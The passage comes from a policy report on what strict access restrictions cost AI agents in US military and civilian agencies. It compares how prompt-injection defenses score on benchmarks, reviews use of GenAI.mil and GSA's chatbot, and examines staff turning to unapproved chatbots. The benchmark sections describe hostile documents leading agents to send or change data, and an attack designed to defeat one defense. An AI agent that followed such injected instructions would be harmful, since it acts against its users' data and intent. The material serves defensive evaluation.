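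Li and colleagues attribute Progent's loss to the larger set of tools. The model that writes the policy makes mistakes about which tools to allow, and over a long task these mistakes accumulate until almost every useful tool is blocked. The setup may also have contributed, since *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) reports that the software for running Progent on AgentDyn leaves policy updates off by default. Without updates, the agent cannot gain a permission it later finds it needs. But Li and colleagues describe Progent as updating its policy during the task, so it is unclear whether the default setting affected their result. *Evolution Under Fire* also left CaMeL out of another benchmark because adapting it would have meant replacing the core of the defense.

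*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) also used AgentDojo, with a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, that wrote Progent's policies as well. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. The rate was 2.6 percent against an attack the testers designed specifically for Progent. This is encouraging, given how badly other kinds of defense have done once attackers adapt, but the testers tried only one such attack and acknowledge that it may have been weak.

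Utility under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls for each task. The results also show that a defense can reduce utility in one kind of work while its benefits appear in another. In banking, Progent cut attack success from 19.0 to 1.9 percent without any loss of utility. In the office workspace, it cut utility from 56.3 to 28.5 percent, although no attack had succeeded there even without it. These figures rest on only eight user tasks per setting.

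Progent's results in the five tests, all under attack, look like this:

| Test | Agent's model | Utility without and with Progent | Attack success without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, developers' test | GPT-4o | little change | 39.9% → 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, CapLite comparison | average of 15 open models | 50.2% → 40.6% | 16.7% → 4.9% |
| AgentDojo, June 2026 test on three of the four settings | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% → 27.1% | 25.8% → 4.2% |
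| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 55.5% → 5.8% | 37.8% → 1.7% |
| INFUSE | GPT-4o-mini | 54.0% → 17.0% | 46.5% → 43.0% |

The first and fourth rows use the same agent model, so the difference in utility must come from the tasks or the setup. Within AgentDojo, utility fell more when a small model wrote the policies. The security benefit persisted in every test except the terminal test, where the testers had to rebuild the defense.

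### What an agency can learn from these numbers

None of the benchmarks contains military or government tasks, so an agency should first ask which one its work most resembles. A contracting office that mostly answers routine questions from its files is closer to AgentDojo, and one that works from written taskings is closer to AgentDyn, where the same defense can reduce usefulness several times as much. An agency that buys a coding agent should give more weight to INFUSE.

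A second reason for caution is that none of the tests of these defenses used a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the open models in the CapLite comparison are small. A stronger model may write better programs and policies, as CaMeL's result with o3 suggests, so the defenses could reduce usefulness less today for work that the agent can plan in advance. The loss probably hasn't shrunk much for CaMeL on tasks like AgentDyn's, where the obstacle is the fixed plan. The defenses may also add less protection now, since newer models resist more injections by themselves.

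The benchmarks also don't measure how often an agency will face an attack. Suppose an office gives its agent 1,000 tasks, and 10 of them involve a hostile document. At the average rates in the CapLite comparison, an undefended agent would complete about 593 tasks and carry out one or two attacks. With Progent, it would complete about 438 and carry out roughly one attack per 2,000 tasks. The office would therefore lose about 130 completed tasks for each attack it prevented. If only one task in 10,000 involved a hostile document, it would lose about 13,000 per attack prevented. Whether either tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what a successful attack could do.

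The percentage of tasks completed also doesn't measure how much a tool contributes to the mission. AgentDojo gives counting the day's appointments the same weight as paying a bill. If an office asked its tool 99 routine questions and made one urgent request to redirect a shipment of spare parts, a tool that failed only the urgent request would score 99 percent. A score can also understate a tool's value. A tool that writes forty correct notices but cannot send them would fail that task on a benchmark, although it has saved the specialist most of the work.

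None of these tests measures a plain read-only deployment, which is what an agency is most likely to choose. The nearest equivalent is AgentDojo's tool filter, in which the model picks the tools it expects to need before reading anything and loses access to the rest. The filter cut attack success to 7.5 percent with GPT-4o, largely because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something. It also reduced utility without attacks, from 47.2 to 32.7 percent on eight of the open models in the CapLite comparison and from 53.3 to 8.3 percent with GPT-4o on AgentDyn.

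A read-only tool would fail at different tasks from these, since it couldn't complete any that end in sending a message or changing a record. An agency could roughly estimate its own loss by counting how many staff requests end that way.

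## What have restrictions cost military and agency staff in practice?

No US agency appears to have published how many staff requests its restrictions block. The public evidence consists mainly of users' comments, official user counts and one evaluation of a civilian agency's chatbot. It shows that staff run into limits on what their tools can access, but not how much work they lose as a result, because the same tools also had faults unrelated to security.

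### The launch of GenAI.mil

The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Defense Department staff access to commercial language models. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced it on 9 December 2025 in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first product. Lopez (2025) reported in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* that it appeared on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors. Staff could enter controlled unclassified information (CUI), which they are not allowed to put into a public chatbot. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to log in and start using GenAI.mil immediately.

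About a week later, DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* collected reactions from current and former personnel, most of whom spoke anonymously. One defense official said, "People are furious that it brings less capability than NIPRGPT." The Air Force Research Laboratory had offered NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot, since June 2024, and the department was shutting it down. The remark is the most direct claim that staff lost functions when they moved to the new platform, but the article does not say which ones.

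The article's more detailed criticism, also from a defense official, was about the data Gemini drew on. Earlier military tools let users build their own collections of documents for the model to search. Gemini also used stored copies of web pages by default, which the official thought would badly damage accuracy. Users could turn this off, but nobody had trained them to look for the setting. The official wanted the tool to read less outside material, which is the opposite of a complaint about strict least privilege.

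Some other users were pleased. A senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the department had provided, if not the best. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures for his company and said it covered points he hadn't considered. A reservist used it to write 60-day training plans, which were usable but generic and lacked the military's doctrinal terms. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the platform until somebody explained which tasks it was for. Permission to send email or edit records would have made little difference to these four users.

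### What its agents can reach

In March 2026, *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) announced Agent Designer, a Google feature that lets staff build agents on GenAI.mil without writing code. The Department of War promised in *Launch of Agent Designer* that the agents could perform multi-step tasks and "ingest various data sources". Staff built more than 103,000 of them in under five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). An unnamed official said that some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and estimates of what an operation will require, which a person is then supposed to review. The agents have an authorization to operate at Impact Level 5. The official said that this authorization sets "clear operational boundaries" but did not describe them.

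In spring 2026, Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, reviewed the platform in DefenseScoop (*Improved but incomplete*). He had built an agent that wrote a news brief every morning, but it could not email the brief to his team or even to him. Agents could use public sources and uploaded files, but could not search email or SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. An agent with those limits would leave four of the seven steps in the late-delivery request to the contract specialist.

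These are the limits one would expect from strict least privilege, but Schaeffer does not say that security officials imposed them. Google or the department may not have built the connections yet. He links only one limit to security, the model's inability to refer back to earlier chats, and he mentions security only as a possible reason for it.

He also describes faults that look more like unfinished software than access restrictions. The tool often failed when asked to produce a formatted document, and it could not make spreadsheets, so a user who wanted survey results in one had to copy the text and build the file by hand. That probably takes much longer than pasting a finished brief into an email, so this fault may have taken up more of Schaeffer's time than the missing email connection.

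The department has since begun to give the platform more to read. In June 2026, CDAO (2026) announced that it was moving the data from GAMECHANGER, a search tool for defense policy, into GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. This could help with work like the reservist's training plans if the collection includes the relevant doctrine. It also adds less injection risk than connecting the platform to email would, because outsiders don't normally write the department's policies.

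### ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

On 31 August 2026, the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, versions of OpenAI's and Elon Musk's models that it has approved for CUI. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* lists their initial features. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, files, projects, custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular task) and an "Offline Search" function that gives citations. Grok offered several reasoning modes, customizable workspaces, persistent projects and reusable "playbooks".

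The department said that ChatGPT Mil would get "additional features sequenced over time", but did not name them or explain why they would come later. They might include connections that security officials were still testing, or features that OpenAI had not finished adapting. So the delay alone is not evidence that officials restricted the tool to prevent prompt injection.

The approval process made staff wait. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work on a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information began in February, and that in June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July. It arrived almost two months later than expected. A former defense official described an "arduous" process in which the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment and the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get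 in or the model could get out. The article doesn't say how much of the delay security testing caused.

When ChatGPT Mil opened, staff got GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI already had GPT-5.6 Terra and promised to add it soon. A contract specialist who used the newer model at home might find the approved one worse at the same task and blame security restrictions, when the difference was the model's age. Adding newer models can close this gap without any change in access. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported that the department added two newer Gemini models in April.

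Anthropic's Claude is missing for a different reason, a procurement dispute. The company wanted contract terms that would stop the department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose, and later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled in August that the label was unlawful. The dispute has left staff who would do better work with Claude worse off.

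### What the user counts show

Officials have reported rapid growth in the use of GenAI.mil, though they have not always counted the same thing. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that the department had only 80,000 AI users the previous December. An official told DefenseScoop that the platform had 1.1 million "unique users" (each person counted once) by early February. Another official reported 1.2 million "discrete users" on 23 April, according to DefenseScoop (2026). By late June, CDAO said that over 1.6 million people "have used" the platform, and Kelley (2026) reported nearly 1.7 million on 2 July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

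The 80,000 figure is a doubtful starting point because NIPRGPT alone had 700,000 users before it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Michael may have meant people who were active at a particular time. If so, comparing his figure with a running total exaggerates the growth.

A running total also can't fall when people stop using a tool, so weekly figures are more informative. Graham (2026) reported one on 24 September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Those 2 million users exceed the running total of 1.7 million that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) had reported at the start of the month in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Either several hundred thousand people joined within weeks, perhaps to try ChatGPT, or the two figures count different things. The most active group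 is much smaller, at about half a million people, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

Claims about daily use are harder to believe. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quotes Michael as saying in the June remarks that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day". The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* restated this as 1.5 million daily users, and a Google-sponsored page, Defense One's *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, claims 1.7 million. But two weeks after Michael spoke, only about 1.6 million people had ever used the platform, so a figure of 1.5 million daily users would require nearly all of them to use it every day.

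The number of prompts also suggests light use. CDO Magazine (2026) reported in May that 1.3 million users had sent a little over 57 million prompts. That is about 44 per user since December, or two or three a week.

Estimates of the share of the workforce that has used GenAI.mil differ because sources use different workforce totals. The 1.7 million users are about 57 percent of the 3 million staff in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, puts the same number at just over 42 percent of the "total defense population", which implies about 4 million people.

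The number of agents is similarly uncertain. CDAO said in June that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands", while Edwards (2026) put the number at more than 100,000 in July, about the same as in April. Agents account for only a small part of the platform's use. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense in April reported about 180,000 sessions a week, each being one person using one agent once. So at most 15 percent of the people who had ever logged in could have used an agent in a typical week. The feature was only weeks old then, so the low use may be due to its newness as much as its limits.

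Better counts still wouldn't show how useful the tool is. Hegseth had ordered staff to use it, so some people probably logged in and got little from it. A heavily restricted tool can also attract many satisfied users, because drafting and summarising don't require much access. The popular agents don't show what staff would do with a less restricted tool either, since few people will build an agent to answer vendors' emails if it can't open the mailbox.

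### Claims of time saved and doubts about quality

Michael's best-known example is a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours and that GenAI.mil could draft in five. He presented this as the kind of thing users say, and did not name a report or say how long anyone spent checking the draft. CDAO says staff have cut many tasks "from months to days". Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, describes a team streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. None of these claims comes with a measurement comparing the same work with and without the tool.

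If the congressional example is roughly right, strict limits may hinder some kinds of work very little. Michael describes a user who uploads the relevant papers and asks for a draft, which requires no access to email or agency records. An agency that made its tool read-only would keep nearly all of that saving.

The draft would save less time if it needed a lot of correction. The corporal who praised GenAI.mil also warned that users must check its output. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, quotes the instruction "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can", which could encourage staff to submit weak drafts. An error in a report to Congress would take up somebody else's time, which a measure of the drafter's saved hours would not include.

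The most specific estimate for the military as a whole comes from a Wharton School study published four months before GenAI.mil opened. Using government, academic and industry data about what the technology might do, Stiles and Netessine (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, estimated that generative AI could raise labor productivity by as much as 17 percent among active-duty and civilian staff. Because this figure is a potential gain, any gap between it and actual savings can't be attributed to restrictions.

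In the study, people in the field also rated the value as high for intelligence, logistics and administration, and moderate for command, combat and infrastructure. Much of the administrative work consists of reading and writing documents, which a restricted tool can still do. But a former naval aviator quoted in the study describes crews gathering data on weather, intelligence, personnel and the aircraft before a routine flight, then entering more data afterwards. A tool limited to uploaded files would leave much of that work to the crew.

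### The General Services Administration's chatbot

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, published a more systematic study of its own chatbot in 2025. *Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) chat tools* combines usage logs from the first five weeks after launch, 21 March to 25 April 2025, with an employee survey and six follow-up interviews. In those weeks, 3,959 people, about 35 percent of employees, used the chatbot at least once. Half of them sent six prompts or fewer.

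The 281 survey respondents most often blamed answer quality for not using the chatbot more, with 33 percent citing inaccurate content and 33 percent citing poor output quality. When asked about drawbacks, 52 percent chose the chatbot's lack of integration into their workflows.

That last complaint is the closest to a cost of restriction. If a chatbot can't open a contract file or put its answer into the record, the user has to copy text back and forth. But the evaluators don't say whether security officials had refused this access or developers had not yet built it. They recommended developing the chatbot alongside GSA's other AI and office tools.

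Respondents who had only tried the chatbot most often named poor or inaccurate output as a barrier, while daily users most often named a lack of features. People may notice missing functions more once they rely on a tool, so a survey of mostly casual users could understate how much restrictions hinder staff. This is weak evidence, though, because only 39 daily users responded and "features" could mean many things besides access to data.

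Daily users were also much more likely to respond, making up 2 percent of GSA's staff but 14 percent of respondents. People who had never used the chatbot made up about 65 percent of staff but 26 percent of respondents. The 52 percent is therefore not the share of all employees who wanted better integration. Among respondents who avoided the chatbot but used other AI tools, the most common reason was that they preferred another tool. The evaluators list Gemini and ChatGPT among the tools available at the time, so using another tool wasn't necessarily shadow AI.

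Users named efficiency and time savings as the main benefit, but the evaluation did not measure how much time they saved.

### Separating restriction from other causes

Most of the complaints have at least one plausible explanation besides restricted access:

| Complaint | Reported by | Could restricted access explain it? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot email its brief | Schaeffer | Yes | Connection not yet built |
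| Agent cannot search email or SharePoint | Schaeffer | Yes | Connection not yet built, scattered data |
| Failed documents and no spreadsheets | Schaeffer | Probably not | Unfinished software |
| Less capability than NIPRGPT | DefenseScoop | Unclear | Features missing from a new product |
| Generic training plans | DefenseScoop | Partly, if the tool could not search doctrine | Weak prompts, limits of the model |
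| Inaccurate or poor answers | GSA | Partly, if the tool lacked relevant records | Limits of the model, missing training |
| Not integrated into workflows | GSA | Possibly | Connections not yet built |

Wider permissions would not fix some of these problems. Stiles and Netessine describe the department's security requirements, digital systems and data stores as "labyrinthine" and warn that agents need data they can easily find, compare and trust. If the office keeps delivery dates in one system and contracts in another, and the two systems use different names for the same vendor, an assistant with access to both may still fail to match the records.

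Security rules can also make a tool worse without restricting its functions. Vendors often want to use a client's data to adapt a model to the client's work, as Stiles and Netessine explain, but the department's controls keep them from licensing to other customers any models trained on sensitive data. This makes it harder to agree on a price and could leave staff with a model less suited to military work.

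Distrust has a similar effect. Several people told DefenseScoop that they didn't know who could see their prompts or whether vendors would train on them. Someone worried about this may withhold details the model needs, get a vague answer and conclude that the tool is weak.

None of the public evidence from real deployments shows how much restrictions alone slow staff down or worsen their work. To measure this, an agency would have to give comparable staff the same model and tasks, vary only what the tool may read or do, and compare the time taken and the quality of the results. The benchmarks in the previous section are closer to this design, but their tasks are invented. Schaeffer's account is the best evidence from the field because he names actions his agent could not take, but it is one user's experience and he did not measure the time he lost.

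Restrictions could also hinder staff more than their complaints suggest. Schaeffer noticed the missing email connection because he wanted to send a brief he already had, but a contract specialist who has never had a tool that could check every open delivery each week is unlikely to report its absence in a survey.

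## Do restrictions push staff toward unapproved chatbots?

Tight restrictions probably push some staff toward unapproved chatbots, but no public study shows how many. Surveys find that people in government and business often use AI tools their employers haven't approved, but most provide little information about why. The clearest evidence comes from workplaces that banned AI or offered no approved tool, which differs from offering one that is too limited.

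### The argument for displacement

Displacement is work that moves to an unapproved tool because the approved one is missing or too restricted. The argument that strict least privilege causes displacement is that staff take some of the work the approved tool cannot do to commercial chatbots, because the chatbots can do it and using them is easy and seldom punished.

Staff have work that approved tools cannot do. Schaeffer's agent on GenAI.mil, for instance, wrote a news brief every morning but could not email it.

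A commercial chatbot may not be able to do this work. Strict least privilege mostly removes access to the agency's own systems, which a chatbot on a personal account can't reach either. If the contract specialist's assistant can't send email, ChatGPT can't send it from the agency's mailbox either. The specialist has more to gain from switching when the approved tool lacks something that doesn't depend on agency systems, such as web search.

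| What the approved tool lacks | Could a chatbot on a personal account supply it? |
|---|---|
| Sending email from the agency's account | No |
| Changing agency records | No |
| Searching the agency's files | Only files the user uploads |
| Searching the web | Yes |
| Making a spreadsheet | Usually |
| A newer model | Usually |

An agent installed on the specialist's work computer could do more, because it might be able to open whatever the specialist can. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents software for finding such agents on company computers. But agencies generally control what staff can install, so setting one up is harder than opening a website.

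Ordinary chatbots are easy to use. Gallup points out that a federal analyst can draft a report with one and need little help from the IT department. A subscription costs $20 or $30 a month, too little for purchasing officials to notice, according to Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks*. An agency can block chatbot sites on its network, but a specialist can still retype a paragraph into a chatbot on a personal phone.

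Evidence on whether workers are punished for using unapproved AI is mixed, and it comes from what workers report or expect. In a survey of 2,000 people described in MSP Channel's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace*, only 21 percent thought their employer would overlook unapproved AI use if the work got done on time. But in a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, 57 percent of those using unapproved tools said their direct managers knew and supported it. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, which reports the Cybernews results, adds that only 10 percent of all respondents worked under a strict ban. A federal employee who puts CUI into a public chatbot is breaking a clear rule and probably has more to fear.

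Even if each premise is partly true, the effect could be small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an office has 1,000 tasks a month that it would like an AI tool to do, and the approved tool can't do 300 of them. If a commercial chatbot could do 60 of those 300, and staff would break the rules for one in ten of the 60, six tasks a month would move to the chatbot. If the approved tool's main fault was an outdated model, the chatbot might be able to do 250 of the 300, and 25 would move. How many tasks move therefore depends heavily on what the agency has restricted. This example leaves out any unapproved use that would have happened anyway.

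### Why employees work around security rules

Research on older kinds of security rule supports the idea that people weigh the trouble a rule causes them. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They found that employees consider both the effort of complying and the benefits to themselves and the organisation.

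The "budget" is the limited effort an employee will put into security for the organisation's sake. Every rule uses up some of it. Whether someone follows a rule depends on how much effort they have left as well as how tedious the rule is, and someone who has nearly run out may break even an easy one. So the same restriction could have different effects in different offices. A specialist who has already changed two passwords, encrypted an attachment and answered eighty approval requests may have little patience left for a chatbot that can't search the web.

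Seventeen interviews can show how people reason, but not how often they act on that reasoning. Later research in two large organisations, based on 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses, described a pattern of "shadow security", in which employees adapted official measures or devised their own when they thought the official ones hurt their productivity too much. For example, a specialist might delete the vendor's name and prices before pasting an email into ChatGPT. This is still shadow AI, even though the specialist cares about security. Neither set of interviews can show how much compliance would fall if an employer made a particular rule stricter, because measuring that would require changing the rule and observing the result.

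Military staff have worked around restrictions on other software. The DoD Inspector General (2025), who audits the Defense Department, reviewed seven earlier reports and found cases where personnel broke policies on information security, messaging and record-keeping. According to one of the reports, some staff used unauthorized video apps and personal laptops and phones for work when the pandemic sent them home. Department policy forbids using outside messaging systems for convenience. Strict rules evidently don't stop every workaround, although the start of a pandemic is a poor guide to how staff normally behave.

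Some employees may also need a chatbot more than their colleagues. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight of them worked at companies that did not allow generative AI, and some of the eight admitted using it secretly. One participant described being unable to press a series of buttons to find a chat message while everyone in a meeting waited. Another, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to unauthorized use when people seemed to use AI responsibly and their work improved. An average across all staff would not show how much a restriction matters to the employees who most need a chatbot.

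### What surveys show about unapproved use

Thomson Reuters, which sells software and information to professionals, has published the most direct figure for government. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that about 27 percent of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved, compared with 34 percent of professionals across industries. Butler doesn't give the number of government respondents or the exact question.

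Reported unapproved use is lower in government, even though rules there tend to be stricter. This may suggest that restrictions aren't the main cause, but it doesn't refute the argument that they push staff toward unapproved chatbots, because government staff may have less use for AI or be less willing to admit breaking a rule. Butler also writes that outright bans tend to make staff hide their use, but offers no data to support this.

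Public First tried to link unapproved AI use to its causes in its *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. The survey measured "enablement", meaning access to approved tools, technical support and investment. Where enablement was low, 64 percent of enthusiastic AI users reported using personal logins, and 70 percent reported using AI for work without their manager's knowledge. Public First treats this as a clear sign that gaps in access drive shadow AI.

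This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Public First doesn't give the same percentages for enthusiastic users in well-supported workplaces, so readers can't tell how much difference support makes. The enablement score also partly reflects whether people use workplace tools instead of personal ones, so a workplace where many people use personal logins will tend to score lower, whatever their reasons. This creates some of the link that Public First reports.

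*Shadow AI Crisis*, a later report by the security software company Kiteworks, at one point applies the 64 percent to all public servants in agencies without approved tools. The figure covers only enthusiastic users in places with low enablement. Kiteworks also gives the US sample as 301 people. A question put to all 301 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the margin would be wider for that group of enthusiastic users because there would have been far fewer of them.

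The same index contains evidence that people who lack a workplace AI tool often go without AI at work. In organisations with low enablement, 33 percent of those who used AI in their personal lives never used it at work, although they knew how to use a chatbot and probably had access to one. When an approved tool lacks a function, staff may turn to an unapproved chatbot, but they may also do the work by hand or not do it at all.

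The Cybernews survey comes closest to measuring whether approved tools are good enough. It found that 59 percent of employees used unapproved AI, 52 percent had approved tools from their employer, and 33 percent said those tools fully met their needs. The share of people with approved tools who were fully satisfied could be about 63 percent or only 33 percent, because it is unclear whether the reported 33 percent is a share of all employees surveyed or only of those with approved tools.

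Under either reading, the published results don't show whether the dissatisfied employees were the ones using unapproved tools, or whether security rules contributed to their dissatisfaction. Unapproved AI was also used by 93 percent of executives and senior managers, who are best placed to get a better tool approved, so lack of access is unlikely to be their only reason.

There appears to be no public survey of how often US service members use unapproved chatbots, or why. An opinion piece in Small Wars Journal describes the temptation to use language models for evaluations, awards and other personnel paperwork because the military expects more work than people have time to do. That workload explains why a soldier might want a chatbot, but not why they would choose an unapproved one, since even a tightly restricted approved tool can draft an award recommendation.

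### Habit and other explanations

People also use unapproved chatbots because they already know them. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports an October 2025 survey of 2,003 UK employees, including at least 500 in the public sector. It found that 71 percent had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. When asked why, 41 percent said they were used to them in their personal life, and 28 percent said their company didn't provide an approved option. Microsoft sells approved AI tools to employers, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but that interest is less likely to explain why more people cited habit than the lack of an approved tool.

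Microsoft found that 49 percent of these employees had used the chatbots to draft or answer workplace communications, 40 percent to draft materials such as reports and presentations, and 22 percent for finance tasks. An approved chatbot with no access to any other system can do most of this drafting, so taking away a tool's permission to send email or edit records would not explain why someone used ChatGPT to draft a letter.

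Some employees who have an approved tool still use others. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, in which 58 percent of employees regularly used AI at work. Of these, 70 percent used free public tools and 42 percent used tools their employer provided. These figures add up to 112 percent, so at least 12 percent used both. Some of the free tools may have been approved, but 44 percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies.

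Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, also says that shadow AI continues in government agencies that provide authorized tools. It cites an EY survey in which 72 percent of federal respondents said their agency had made a tool available, but gives no figure for how many of them used other tools. It also describes AI features built into ordinary software, such as grammar checkers, which staff may use without realising they need approval. Staff who do this aren't trying to get around a restriction.

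Curiosity is another cause. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, Pentagon staff used it for days before the department blocked it, according to a security executive cited in ITPro's *CISA's interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*. NIPRGPT had been available for more than seven months by then. The staff may have wanted something NIPRGPT couldn't do, or just to try a product that was in the news. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* lists curiosity alongside unmet need and time pressure, and adds that some people hide their AI use because they fear colleagues will think them lazy.

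Security officials accept that policy is part of the cause. In September 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that employees were likely to keep adopting new AI services where "cybersecurity policies cannot meet business needs", as quoted in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*. The agency had taken a similar view of unapproved software in general in *Spotlight on shadow IT* (Simon B, 2023), which encouraged organisations to let staff speak openly about policies that keep them from working effectively. This is informed judgment from people who advise many organisations, but the NCSC relied on Microsoft's survey for the scale of shadow AI. The agency too mentions familiarity as a reason people stay with their own chatbot.

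All these surveys are correlational. They record who uses unapproved tools at one moment and don't test whether changing the restrictions changes that use. If a survey found more unapproved use in offices with restrictive tools, the restrictions might have driven staff away, or security officials might have tightened the tools because staff were already careless with data. Restrictive tools and unapproved use might also both be common in offices with a lot of urgent paperwork.

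### Having no tool and having a restricted one

Much of the evidence that restrictions push staff toward unapproved chatbots concerns people with no approved tool, and it may not apply to people with a read-only one. In the MSP Channel survey, 63 percent thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. Someone could hold that view and still refuse to use unapproved tools once the company provided an approved one, even a limited one. The contract specialist with a read-only assistant can already summarise contracts and word notices, so a personal chatbot adds less than it would in an office with no AI.

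A limited tool could also increase unapproved use. Staff who had never tried a chatbot may learn from the approved one what such tools are good for, and then notice what theirs lacks. In the General Services Administration's evaluation of its chatbot, daily users complained most often of missing features. Reactions to GenAI.mil fit either possibility. Some users were pleased with it and others thought they had lost capability, but nobody has reported what the second group did next.

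In the same survey, about 34 percent of respondents used free versions of AI tools that their company had approved. They may have found the company's version too restricted, but they may equally have lacked a licence or already been logged in to their own account. An agency that loosened the restrictions on its tool would bring back only the staff who avoided it because of them.

### Homeland Security allows commercial chatbots, then bans them

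The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has had both a permissive and a restrictive policy. In October 2023 its chief information officer, Eric Hysen, wrote in a memo that DHS "must enable and encourage" staff to use commercial generative AI responsibly, FedScoop reported. Staff had to get permission first and could use it only with information that was already public. Hysen told FedScoop there was "clear demand" for ChatGPT and Claude 2. DHS conditionally approved both, along with Bing Chat and the image generator DALL-E 2, and its privacy office planned to observe how staff used them, according to MeriTalk.

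In December 2024 DHS launched its own chatbot, DHSChat. Boyce (2024) announced in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* that it was open to about 19,000 headquarters employees and to pilot users in ten of the department's agencies. It used the same technology as the commercial tools but ran in a secure environment, so staff could give it nonpublic data. It could not yet search the department's policies and other internal information, a feature Boyce hoped to add later. By then, thousands of employees had received training and were using commercial chatbots with permission.

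DHS withdrew that permission in May 2025. The Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, told its members to stop using commercial tools for work immediately and to cancel any subscriptions. *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) listed DHSChat and two military chatbots, CamoGPT and NIPRGPT, as replacements. DHSChat had just opened to the whole Coast Guard. Members could upload up to 20 documents to it, including most CUI, personal information and law enforcement material.

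DHS does not appear to have published how many people kept using commercial chatbots after the ban, so it is unclear whether the ban pushed any work onto unapproved tools. A rule can also create shadow AI without anyone changing what they do. An analyst who used Claude to summarise public reports in April 2025 was following policy, but doing the same thing in June was shadow AI. Surveys before and after the ban could therefore have recorded a sharp rise in shadow AI even if nobody had changed how they worked.

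The change helped staff who worked with nonpublic documents, because they could do more with DHSChat than DHS had ever allowed them to do with ChatGPT. Staff who worked only with public information gained little from the new tool's security and lost the products they had been using. If the ban caused unapproved use, that use was probably mostly among people like the analyst, whose work was the least sensitive.

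### The CISA director's uploads

In summer 2025, soon after the ban, Madhu Gottumukkala used public ChatGPT for work while he was acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps defend government networks. A letter to him from Senator Chuck Grassley (2026) cites a January 2026 Politico report that he had uploaded "sensitive contracting documents". According to ITPro, the documents were marked "for official use only", a label for sensitive but unclassified material. The uploads set off automated security warnings, and DHS held an internal review.

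A CISA spokeswoman told MeriTalk that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was short-term and limited. CISA blocks ChatGPT by default but had given some employees a temporary exception. ITPro and *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) nevertheless presented the incident as an example of shadow AI.

Whether it was shadow AI depends on what the exception covered. If it allowed him to upload contracting documents, then CISA had approved the use, however unwise that was. If it allowed only public information, he was using an approved tool in an unapproved way. Any use after the exception expired would also have been unapproved, whatever the documents contained. CISA said he last used ChatGPT in mid-July, while Politico reported warnings as late as the first week of August. Grassley asked CISA for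 the facts needed to settle the question: the reason for the exception, its scope and any guidance that came with it.

The case is weak evidence for displacement because CISA has not said publicly why he wanted ChatGPT. By late June, Coast Guard members could put material marked "for official use only" into DHSChat, and he could have done so too if he had the same access. He may have needed a feature that DHSChat lacked, thought ChatGPT gave better answers, or been more used to it.

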